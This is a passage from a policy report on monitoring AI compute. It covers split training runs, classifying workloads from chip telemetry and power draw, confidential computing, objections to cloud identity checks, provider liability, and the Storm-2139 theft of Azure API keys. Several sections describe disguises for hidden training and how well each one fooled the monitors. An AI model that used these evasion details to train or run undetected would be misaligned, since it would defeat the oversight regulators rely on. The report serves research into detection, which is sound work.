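Even a perfect count gives only an upper limit on the size of any one job. The customer in the example might have trained ten models of 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations each, or spent most of the 100 days answering its users' questions. The layout of the network helps a little, because two groups of machines that have no way to exchange data cannot be working together on the same job.

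### When a customer splits the work

Now suppose the customer rents a second lot of 20,000 chips from another provider on the same terms. Together, the two lots perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The customer's total is over the threshold, but its use at each provider is under it. Egan and Heim worried about this kind of structuring.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way to catch compute structuring. They argue from stated assumptions and ran no experiment. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model, and that these providers know their customers' identities and share reports of large jobs with one another or with a regulator, using customer codes in place of names. They also assume that a developer wants the model within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer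 will be out of date.

Each provider would first label its customers' jobs by comparing three figures with set limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job over all three limits would count as training, and a job over one or two as potential training. Because the aim is to find fragments of larger training runs, the limit on total operations has to be far below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations where the threshold is 10²⁶.

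For each customer, the method then adds up the labelled jobs in a given period that ran one after another, since these might be stages of a single run. It also adds up jobs that ran side by side while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, an inspector takes a closer look.

Seferis and Fist would set the limit on the rate of computation so low that a developer who stayed under it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years gives about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Each half of the example runs at 8 × 10¹⁸, so both providers would have reason to look at this customer even before they shared information. But the limit would also catch many more customers. About 2,700 of these chips at 40% utilisation would reach it, and far more companies can rent 2,700 chips than 40,000. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections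 because they expect only a few companies to be large enough to matter, but that is harder to believe with a limit this low.

The assumption about the number of providers is also doubtful. A developer who splits a run can use only providers too small to host all of it, so the smaller GPU rental firms would have to report as well.

The method adds up the jobs of one customer. If the jobs are split between two companies with the same hidden owner, each company's total will leave out the other's jobs. Monitoring use therefore depends on the know-your-customer (KYC) checks it is supposed to supplement. Even a correct total is not proof of misuse, because a company that trained two unrelated models at two providers could produce the same total without doing anything wrong. An inspector would need evidence that the jobs were parts of one training run, such as regular traffic between them.

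That evidence may become harder to find. When many chips train one model, they normally exchange so much data after every training step that developers keep them in one building. Newer methods exchange data far less often. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut the traffic about 500-fold, but only with models of at most a billion parameters on four servers. They think the traffic of a frontier training run would be easy to notice even after a cut of that size, but they concede that their method fails if the parts of a run can work almost independently.

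Other researchers are less confident. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that the new methods make splitting much more feasible and that catching it will be difficult unless providers share information, but leaves open how likely anyone is to try. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if the trend continues. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates monitoring internet traffic as probably ineffective against a determined and capable developer. It considers chip tracking, whistleblowers, and ordinary intelligence and police work more promising.

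These doubts apply mainly to traffic between sites. A run split into parts that exchange little data still uses chip-hours, and if the chips are rented, someone bills for those hours. A government that wanted to act on split runs would do better to invest in pooling billing records than in monitoring the network.

### Telling training from other work

A provider cannot distinguish training from other heavy work just by counting operations. It needs workload classification, which means inferring the kind of job from outside signals. This is possible because different jobs use the chips in different ways. A model answers a question by passing data forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a piece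 of text takes about three times as many operations as reading it.

Heim and colleagues would first screen customers by the size of their rental. Few customers ask for tens of thousands of chips joined by fast links, so a provider can ignore almost everyone else. It would ask the remaining customers to declare what they intend to run, compare the declaration with the measurements, and have a person follow up when the result was uncertain. The retailer in Johor would declare a recommender system. If its chips then ran for weeks at a steady, high load with hardly any internet traffic, the provider would have reason to ask about the chatbot.

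When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the evidence came from users who were not trying to hide anything. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had released measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and software trained on those data could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Several experiments in 2026 tested cases where someone was trying to hide their activity. The suspect in these experiments is either a cloud tenant, meaning a customer on a provider's machines, or the operator of the data centre.

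#### The customer as suspect

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) comes closest to the ordinary cloud case. Its monitor takes nine measurements that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. It reads them once a second without slowing the job. A customer in this setting controls its own software but not the provider's underlying systems, so it cannot alter the readings directly.

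The dataset contains about 1,400 recordings from nine models of Nvidia GPU, ranging from a laptop chip to data centre chips in groups of eight. Some of the recorded jobs trained models, and others used finished models to produce text or images. The rest had nothing to do with AI, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, which is a program that takes a vote among hundreds of simple decision trees, learned to sort 30-second stretches of these recordings into training and everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

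The researchers then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the monitor in response. Once the monitor had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Providers will eventually encounter new disguises, so the better test is to leave one family of disguises out of the examples and check whether the monitor still detects it. Accuracy on that test averaged 95.2% without the hardest cases and 92.2% with them. In the hardest cases, the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the monitor, and detection ranged from 43% to 87%.

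When the training ran on several chips, the monitor caught at least 99.6% of it, even when the disguise was unfamiliar. This is encouraging because large models need many chips. But the tests used at most eight chips in one machine, while frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips in thousands of machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be at least as distinctive because their chips have to communicate so much, but they have not tested this. They also tested only Nvidia chips, and a real data centre runs a greater variety of harmless jobs than their collection contained.

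That variety matters, because harmless jobs are where false alarms come from.

#### Why most alarms could be false

An accuracy of 98.2% sounds as if nearly every alarm would be right. Whether it would be depends on how common training is among the jobs a provider checks. Rahman and Tajdari report that their monitor caught 98.90% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else (its false-positive rate). Suppose a provider applies it to 10,000 jobs, of which 1% are training:

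| | Jobs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Anything else | 9,900 | 303 | 9,597 |
| All jobs | 10,000 | 402 | 9,598 |

Only 99 of the 402 flags are correct, or about one in four. In the experiment, 97.4% were correct. The share is lower here because training is much rarer. About 62% of the experiment's recordings were of training, while in this invented data centre harmless jobs outnumber training by 99 to 1. With so many harmless jobs, even a small error rate produces more false flags than there are training jobs to catch.

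The provider can raise the share of flags that are correct by checking only the largest jobs. If it checks the 200 largest and half of them are training runs, the same monitor produces about 99 correct flags and three false ones. This is a good reason to start with the size of the rental, as Heim and colleagues suggest. Classification therefore works much better for finding large training runs than for searching thousands of small accounts.

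A second option is to have the monitor flag a job only when the evidence is stronger. It would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari point out that providers and regulators will want different settings, because a provider does not want to accuse paying customers, while a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms.

Watching for longer may help as well. The error rates come from 30-second stretches, and a real job can last for weeks. Averaging over the whole job will remove most of the monitor's mistakes if they are scattered. It won't help when a harmless job resembles training from beginning to end, because the monitor will be wrong about that job every time.

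#### The data centre as suspect

Sometimes the provider itself needs watching. Heim and colleagues note that when an AI developer and its provider are the same company, or have close financial ties, both gain from a false report. A government may also have to rely on a foreign data centre's own account of what its customers run. Readings from the chips are little use in these cases, because the operator controls the software that collects them and could substitute invented figures. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their results would apply to a dishonest operator only if the chips had hardware to protect the readings.

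Researchers have therefore tried instruments that belong to an outside inspector. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million samples a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software used the recordings to distinguish between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

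They added 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It caught the most difficult one between 48% and 88% of the time, and an extra test for the moment when the weights change raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even an operator who escaped detection would have lost time. To use the probe, an inspector needs access to the building and probably a permanent presence there. One chip is also a very small sample of a data centre.

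A single meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter would be enough to detect training. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips warm up or slow down. To track it, Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method used in sonar and in the search for gravitational waves to follow a faint tone that changes pitch.

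When operators did not try to hide training, this method detected at least 96% of it in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a large training run. Of the eight disguises tested, only one seriously reduced detection. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. After a day of monitoring, however, the method had still caught 87% of the hidden runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. The disguise also required 93% more computing to train an equally good model, in a small test on a model of 30 million parameters.

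All the power data in this study came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published measurements, but they built the model of ordinary use themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. The method also responds to any regular rhythm, and some harmless work is just as regular, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight.

#### Checking against a declaration

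All three studies try to detect whether a job is training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a way to check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. The inspector records the chip's current while it runs the declared workload, and software later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. The software needs no examples of training or of disguises, so inspectors don't have to anticipate every disguise.

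In November 2026 Kimpson reported results from 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 chip. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. The software flagged at least 99.9% of stretches containing hidden training, for all five types of disguise. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

It also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The model was tiny, at 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

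The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. When they left out one kind of declared work, the software raised alarms almost continuously during that work, so an inspector would soon have noticed the mistake. Other faults were harder to notice. With one badly assembled set of recordings, the software missed all 188 episodes but stayed quiet during declared work, as a good monitor would. The effect was similar if an operator managed to get training into the reference. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and occasionally test the monitor with training they have arranged. These checks may still not expose every fault, since a damaged monitor can catch obvious training and miss hidden training.

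An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. When the chip did undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the software was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but may have an innocent explanation. The approach would not work for most cloud customers, because they rent general-purpose machines to run whatever they like. It could suit a customer such as the retailer in Johor, whose right to the chips depends on using them for one stated purpose.

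These results are better than some specialists expected. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that classifying work from measurements such as power draw would probably be difficult. They had in mind a government using state resources to hide a treaty violation. None of the 2026 experiments included such an opponent, so the results don't refute that judgement. A commercial customer who has to disguise a job on somebody else's machines is in a much weaker position, and the evidence now suggests that the monitor has the advantage over that customer.

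### What the type of job cannot show

Even if a monitor works perfectly and shows that Pelican Proteins is training a model, the provider still does not know whether the model will design medicines or toxins. The chips perform the same multiplications for both, draw similar power and run for similar lengths of time. A rule about biological training data, like the one in Executive Order 14110, has the same problem. Heim and colleagues concede that a provider cannot check the type of training data without seeing the customer's code or data.

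The same is true once a model is finished. An agent breaking into a company's network can run on the same model and chips as an agent booking flights. Measured from outside, both would look like ordinary use of a model.

Monitoring therefore helps most when the rule depends on the kind or amount of computing. It can reveal an unreported training run, or a customer using chips for a purpose its licence exemption doesn't cover. In those cases it helps with the first step of attribution, linking the act to the workload, which would otherwise rest on the customer's word. It does much less against fraud or intrusion, where the computing is ordinary and the harm happens elsewhere. It also gives no direct evidence of who was using the account, because a thief's training run looks like the account holder's.

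### Proving facts without showing the contents

Confidential computing hides a customer's code and data from the provider, but it could also let the customer prove selected facts about them. Both uses depend on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner cannot look into. Nvidia's H100 and data centre processors from AMD and Intel have one, and cloud companies increasingly offer the feature.

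Suppose the retailer in Johor wants to prove that it is running a recommender system. An auditor whom both sides trust first inspects the program and records its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. When the program later runs in the protected area, the chip calculates the fingerprint again and signs it with a secret key. The provider checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If they match, the provider knows that the approved program is running but learns nothing about the shoppers whose data it processes.

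Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer might use the same technique to show a regulator that it had run a particular safety test on a model, or had not trained on particular data. This would reveal more than any power meter could, because it concerns the contents of the job. They also say that nobody has fully proved these methods in commercial use, and that one proposal for verifying training data still requires the customer to reveal sensitive material to the checker. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

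A proof about one program also doesn't show what the other chips are doing. If the retailer proves what 4,000 of its chips are doing, the remaining 1,000 could be training the chatbot. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a register of chip-hours. The customer accounts for as many hours as it can, and the verifier works out whether the remaining hours would be enough to break the rule. In this case they would, because 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, enough to train a useful chatbot. If the rule applied only above 10²⁶ operations, the same gap would hardly matter.

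Confidential computing may leave a provider with nothing readable to hand over, even when the law compels it to inspect what a customer runs. Heim and colleagues see this as an advantage, since foreign customers might then trust an American provider not to pass their secrets to the US government. But police investigating a crime would lose the same access. They would still have the billing record and the power readings, because confidential computing does not hide the chips and electricity a job uses.

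Customers with something to hide will not volunteer proofs, so a provider or a government would have to demand them. A provider could reasonably require proofs from a company that wants 5,000 chips for an exempt purpose, but could not easily require them from everyone who rents a single GPU by the hour.

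## The case against making providers police their customers

Cloud companies, their trade associations and civil liberties groups oppose much of this. Most of their arguments date from April 2024, when the Commerce Department was taking comments on its proposal for identity checks and reports of large training runs. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Commerce received nearly 500 comments and that Microsoft wanted it to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". Commerce did not consult the public before it issued the remote access rule of November 2026 as an "interim final" rule, a form that agencies often keep for emergencies, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Objectors are therefore commenting on a rule that is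 already in effect.

A common complaint in the 2024 comments was that nobody had shown that identity checks would work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud firms, wrote that Commerce had "zero substantial evidence". It cited a federal advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that checking foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse. But the committee also said that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the options, so its conclusion lacks evidence too.

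### Confidentiality and surveillance

Providers would have had to question Americans to find the foreign customers, so the coalition accused Commerce of trying to "require everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet". The coalition read the definition of covered services as broad enough to include blogs and online folders of family photographs.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supported Commerce's goal but objected to the amount of data providers would have to keep. The proposal would have required them to hold each foreign customer's identity, payment and login records for two years after the account closed. CDT (2024) warned that these records would attract the hackers the proposal was meant to stop, and that journalists and dissidents had the most to lose from a leak. The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights online, expected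 governments to demand the records too, and mentioned harm to civil society organisations in particular (GNI, 2024). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told Commerce it feared that other governments would copy the rule and use it against their critics (CCIA, 2024).

The US-China Business Council said that customers would refuse to hand over details of their AI training because those details are proprietary (USCBC, 2024).

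CDT also argued that Commerce could not use a regulation to override the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Under that law, the government needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to get customer records from a company that offers computing to the public, unless an exception such as consent applies. Commerce wanted providers to include such records in their reports on training runs without a subpoena, order, warrant or exception.

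This objection is strong against reporting but weaker against identity checks. CDT accepted that the Act does not prevent a provider from keeping records. It asked for a shorter list of data, a shorter retention period and prompt destruction of the documents that Americans submit to prove their status. A provider could do all of that and still answer a subpoena after an attack. Without reporting, officials would lose early notice of training runs, but fraud investigations would be little affected.

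### Cost

Commerce estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. In its Federal Register analysis (2024), it estimated that the whole proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The top figure is more than 600 times the bottom one, so the estimate is not much use to a provider planning its budget. Commerce also said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

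The coalition countered with a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. A bank's review of a large corporate client is also a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who rents a server by card. The payments company Stripe has sold automated checks of a passport and a selfie for $1.50 each. Checks on beneficial owners will cost far more, because providers rarely ask who these owners are now and much of the information is private.

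The coalition's better point is about setup costs. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million before it could verify any customers. Commerce assumed that a provider would verify between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. Spread over ten years of new accounts, $1 million comes to $100 per account for a provider with 1,000 a year and $1,000 for a provider with 100. CCIA added that the expense would force providers to withdraw free security services, such as protection against denial-of-service attacks, and take money from the teams that look for abuse.

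A threshold removes most of this problem. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, Pelican Proteins' order would cost about $8.6 million, and even a $4,500 review would add only 0.05% to that. In 2024, Commerce refused to exempt small providers because an attacker could use any one of them to harm an entire network. That reason is fair for rules about intrusion, but it doesn't justify burdening small providers with rules about frontier training, since they could not host such training.

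CCIA complained that Commerce could withdraw its exemption for providers with a good programme against abuse "at any time", without notice or appeal. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, doubted the value of identity checks and preferred the exemption, but wanted Commerce to define the minimum programme and give providers due process before revoking an exemption (IST 2024). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urged Commerce to go ahead with the identity checks alone, refine them with providers, and explain more clearly what risks the reports on AI training would address.

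### The trust of foreign customers

American providers sell to companies and governments that already worry about American surveillance. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, predicted that law-abiding foreigners would choose another provider. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) compared the AI reports to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American courts demand data stored abroad. France has used fears about that law to justify a cloud security label that American firms effectively cannot obtain, and ITIF expected the AI reports to provoke the same reaction.

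Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, describe a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plans threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". They suspect that Mistral, a French AI company with access to Macron, had some influence on the warning.

American officials could answer that the reports would at first concern only a handful of foreign companies, most of which had already promised to share information about their training voluntarily. But that answer does not apply to the identity checks, which had no threshold. Allison and Triolo suggest a better arrangement, in which AI developers report to their own governments and those governments share selected information with one another. An American provider would confirm that its customer had filed a report, without routinely sending the contents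 to Washington. This arrangement would take years to negotiate and would not settle how to treat Chinese developers.

### Displacement

Customers who leave may be harder to watch. The coalition warned that these customers would move to foreign providers with weaker security or closer ties to foreign governments. It noted that a criminal can also buy a used laptop and use an open Wi-Fi connection. The Digital Chamber (2024), a trade group for blockchain companies, doubted that customer checks were feasible at all on networks that pool computers belonging to many separate owners.

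How serious this is depends on how much computing the misuse needs:

| Misuse | Computing needed | Where it could move |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of linked chips for months | Very few other data centres, or the developer's own |
| Training a capable model behind the frontier | About one or two thousand chips for weeks or months | Smaller rental firms, foreign clouds, privately owned chips |
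| Running hundreds of agents at once | Dozens of chips or more | Small rentals from several providers |
| Writing fraudulent emails, or help with one break-in | A hosted model, or one good graphics card | A downloaded model on the criminal's own computer |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is a well-known example of the second row. It did not need an American cloud provider. It trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips, and in January 2025 it released R1, a stronger model based on V3, for anyone to download.

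The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. That same month, the security company ESET found PromptLock, a program that used a downloadable OpenAI model to write scripts for locking a victim's files. PromptLock turned out to be an experiment at New York University, but it showed that malware can use AI without any account for a provider to check.

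Still, not all criminals and spies have switched to downloadable models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its hosted model Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The group could have run a downloaded model, but it presumably found Claude better or more convenient, and so Anthropic could detect and close its accounts. Checks on hosted models can therefore hinder attackers even when alternatives exist, though less so as downloadable models improve.

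The evidence on large rentals is less clear. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If the suspicion is correct, a lot of demand moved to third countries after the United States restricted sales to China. But this is one company under investigation, and its case doesn't measure how much demand moved overall.

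The case also suggests why the November rule is less exposed to displacement than the 2024 proposal was. The proposal bound American providers and their resellers, so a customer could escape it by going to a Malaysian company. The November rule instead depends on which chips are used. Morrison Foerster note that it covers even a controlled American chip inside a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value. To avoid the rule, a customer has to find a data centre with chips outside American control or obtain chips illegally. Doing either is difficult for a customer who needs 20,000 chips, but much easier if they need only 20.

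### Customers wrongly flagged

A business that loses its cloud account may lose its website, records and email at once. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that an American company had no right to enforce European sanctions in India, and Microsoft restored the service within days. A student in Lagos whose passport scan fails an automated check probably could not afford to sue as Nayara did.

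The coalition worried most about people under repressive governments, who have good reasons to hide their names. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider might have had to refuse them because it could not verify their identities. Monitoring also leads to mistakes, because most alarms can be false when misuse is rare.

Providers can reduce the harm by starting with mild measures. Cox Communications, an American internet company, used to warn subscribers whom record companies accused of sharing music illegally, then suspend their connections until they responded, and consider termination only after 13 notices. Cox said the warnings and suspensions ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. The record companies replied that in about two years Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. It can be hard to tell whether a provider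 is lenient to be fair to customers or to keep their business. Gradual measures are also less suited to computer break-ins than to music piracy, because a break-in may be over before the provider receives a second notice.

### What a provider owes when its customer does harm

American courts have made it difficult to hold a company liable merely because a customer misused its service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for aiding terrorism. The companies knew that the group used their platforms but had given it no special treatment. The Supreme Court ruled for them unanimously, because aiding and abetting requires a defendant to take part in the wrong "consciously and culpably" so as to help it succeed. In 2025 the Court rejected Mexico's claim against American gun makers for a similar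 reason. The makers knew that some dealers sold to drug cartels, but Mexico had not tied the makers to particular sales.

Before *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) reached the U.S. Supreme Court, Sony and other record companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used for piracy, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion because Cox kept serving those customers. The Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. Seven justices held that a provider is not liable for a user's copyright infringement merely because it knew about it. The provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement, which a plaintiff can prove by showing either that the provider encouraged the infringement or that the service has no other substantial use. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the Court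 seems to have discarded an older test under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough.

The justices also noted that Cox could match a network address to a subscriber but could not tell which person in a coffee shop or college dormitory had downloaded a song.

A compute provider that rents GPUs to the public on standard terms seems safe from liability under both decisions, even if it knows that some of its customers are criminals, unless it advertises its machines as a refuge for hackers. But *Cox* is a copyright decision, and lower courts may not apply its narrow test to hacking or fraud. Neither decision protects a provider from export controls or sanctions, which the government enforces against the provider for its own conduct.

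European law gives a provider's knowledge more weight. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers cloud hosting as well as social networks. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal material that a customer stores if it does not know about the material, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. A host can also lose this protection against damages claims if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. Suppose a hospital in Lyon tells a provider that one of its rented machines is distributing malware, and gives the address and the time. If the notice is precise enough for a careful provider to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the provider has knowledge and must act or risk losing its protection. If it removes the material or suspends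 the service, it must also give the customer reasons. The protection fits files on a rented machine better than it fits a hosted model's answers, which the customer did not write.

### Why a provider may prefer not to know

A provider whose liability depends on what it knows has a reason not to monitor its customers. Suppose that 20 customers are doing serious harm, and that a monitor costing $100,000 a year would find them all. The provider's staff stop 19 but misjudge one, and that customer's victim has a 10% chance of winning $5 million because the provider's own files prove it was warned. Monitoring then costs the provider an average of $600,000 a year, including $500,000 in expected damages. If it never monitors, it pays nothing because it didn't know about the harm, and all 20 customers continue.

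The result reverses if courts treat a provider as knowing whatever a reasonable check would have found. Each of the 20 customers then exposes the provider to an average loss of $500,000, so not checking costs $10 million. These figures are invented to illustrate a real incentive.

Article 7 of the Digital Services Act deals with part of the problem by ensuring that a provider does not lose its protection merely because it investigates diligently and in good faith. But anything the provider finds still counts as knowledge, so it must be ready to act on it. After *Cox*, an American provider has little to fear from finding evidence of piracy or from ignoring it. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but objected that internet companies could now serve every known infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement".

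Under the November rule, a provider gains little by staying ignorant about its customers. It may instead refuse any customer whose ownership is hard to trace, including honest ones, because losing one contract is less harmful than risking its supply of chips. In 2024 the coalition asked for clear safe harbours, which are rules that protect a provider that has taken specified steps. ITIF pointed out that banks have such protection when they report suspicious customers, while cloud providers do not. A safe harbour would work best if it covered only providers that do the checks, act on the results and let customers appeal.

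### The missing measurements

Better data could settle much of the argument over cost. A sample of providers of different sizes could report what they spent setting up their checks, how many customers they checked and what each check cost, with separate figures for companies and individuals. If a provider with 50 staff can buy the whole service for a few dollars per customer, the cost objection applies mainly to identifying beneficial owners. If setting up the checks costs $1 million, there is a strong case for exempting providers too small to host the jobs that worry the government.

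Wrongful suspensions are harder to count. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report each year how often they could not verify a foreign customer and how often they refused an account. Those numbers would include both forgers and honest people with poor documents. Appeals would not reliably separate the two groups, because many honest customers give up and some guilty ones complain. A better method would be for an independent reviewer to re-examine a random sample of suspensions. If 30 of 200 suspended customers were innocent, the error rate would be about 15%. The reviewer could also record how long each innocent customer had been without service.

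Researchers could test whether the November rule causes displacement by comparing how much computing Chinese-owned customers rented before November 2026 with how much they rent after 17 February 2027, when the 90-day period for existing customers ends. A fall at one data centre would prove little if the same customers had rented 700 H100s, just under the limit, from each of five unrelated companies. The researchers would therefore need each ultimate owner's total across providers, and an estimate of how much computing customers had moved to Chinese chips. No such total exists for small-scale crime, but investigators could at least record, in each case they solve, whether the offender used a hosted model, a rented machine or a downloaded model at home.

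## When the account has been stolen

An investigator who traces a crime to an account on a hosted model may find the name of the person whose credential was stolen. Identity checks at sign-up do little to prevent this, because someone who steals a credential later never has to pass them. The provider's records may be accurate, unlike those for an account opened under a false name, but they don't identify the thief.

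### Why the records point to the victim

When a company's software sends a question to a hosted model, the credential it includes is usually an API key. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, describes how this works on Azure. Each key has 52 random characters, and keys are the default way to access most Azure services. The system looks up the key's account, runs the request and charges that account, so a copied key works as well as the original.

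An unfamiliar network address in the log might be a sign of an intruder. But a customer's travelling staff also connect from many addresses, and an intruder can relay requests through someone else's machine.

The contract may not help the victim either. Under Microsoft's customer agreement, the customer controls its users' access and "is responsible for any use" that breaks the terms. The clause is about the customer's own users, and a court would have to decide whether it also covers a thief.

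Account theft can be rare and still cause most of the misuse a provider sees, because few customers misuse their own accounts. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which thieves are using 100, 90 of them for serious misuse. If one in 2,000 of the other account holders misuses their own account, that adds about 50 cases. The account holder is then the victim in 90 of 140 cases, or 64%. Stricter identity checks that cut the 50 dishonest customers to 10 would reduce total misuse but raise the victims' share to 90%, so the name on the account would become a less reliable indication of who was responsible. These figures are invented, but a provider could calculate the real ones from its own abuse cases.

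### Storm-2139

The best-documented case of stolen access to hosted models began in July 2024. According to Microsoft, its AI incident team noticed that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised pictures of celebrities with an image generator. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft later named the group behind them Storm-2139.

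The keys belonged to several paying customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft told the court that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all of them. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, many came from customers who had left them exposed in public. Some members of the group wrote software for using the keys, and others adapted it and sold access. The buyers made thousands of forbidden images.

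The users' requests imitated those of genuine customers and passed through the group's own relay, which hid where they came from. Someone claimed in an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers that one such relay had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, but if it is roughly right, a single small company's log could contain requests from hundreds of strangers.

Microsoft opened the service only to customers who met its criteria, and required them to give accurate names and contact details. A security specialist quoted by Information Security Buzz argues that this vetting made approved customers' keys more valuable to thieves, since criminals could not easily open accounts themselves. Keys from customers with permission to loosen the content filters would be worth the most. Stricter checks on new accounts may therefore encourage the theft of keys from existing ones.

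#### From ten unnamed people to four names

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, the filing date given in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). At that point it knew them only by the websites and software they used, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*. A lawsuit gives the plaintiff access to the court's powers even when it doesn't know the defendants' names.

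The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Masada, a Microsoft lawyer, explained in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would help the company gather evidence about who ran the scheme and how they made money from it. A lawsuit also allows discovery, in which one side can use the court's authority to demand documents and testimony. Companies that are not part of the case must also answer subpoenas, including hosting companies that would ignore an informal request.

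After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group "started giving up information on each other", a Microsoft investigator recalled. They speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were. People on one forum discussed the real name of a man who called himself "Fiz" and posted a link to a LinkedIn profile. Others wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame someone else, and one person told them by email to look for "drago".

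On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four people it accuses of building or running the service: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" but does not say which evidence led to which name. It had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but did not name them because of possible criminal cases. Seven alleged users of the service remained anonymous.

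#### What led to the names

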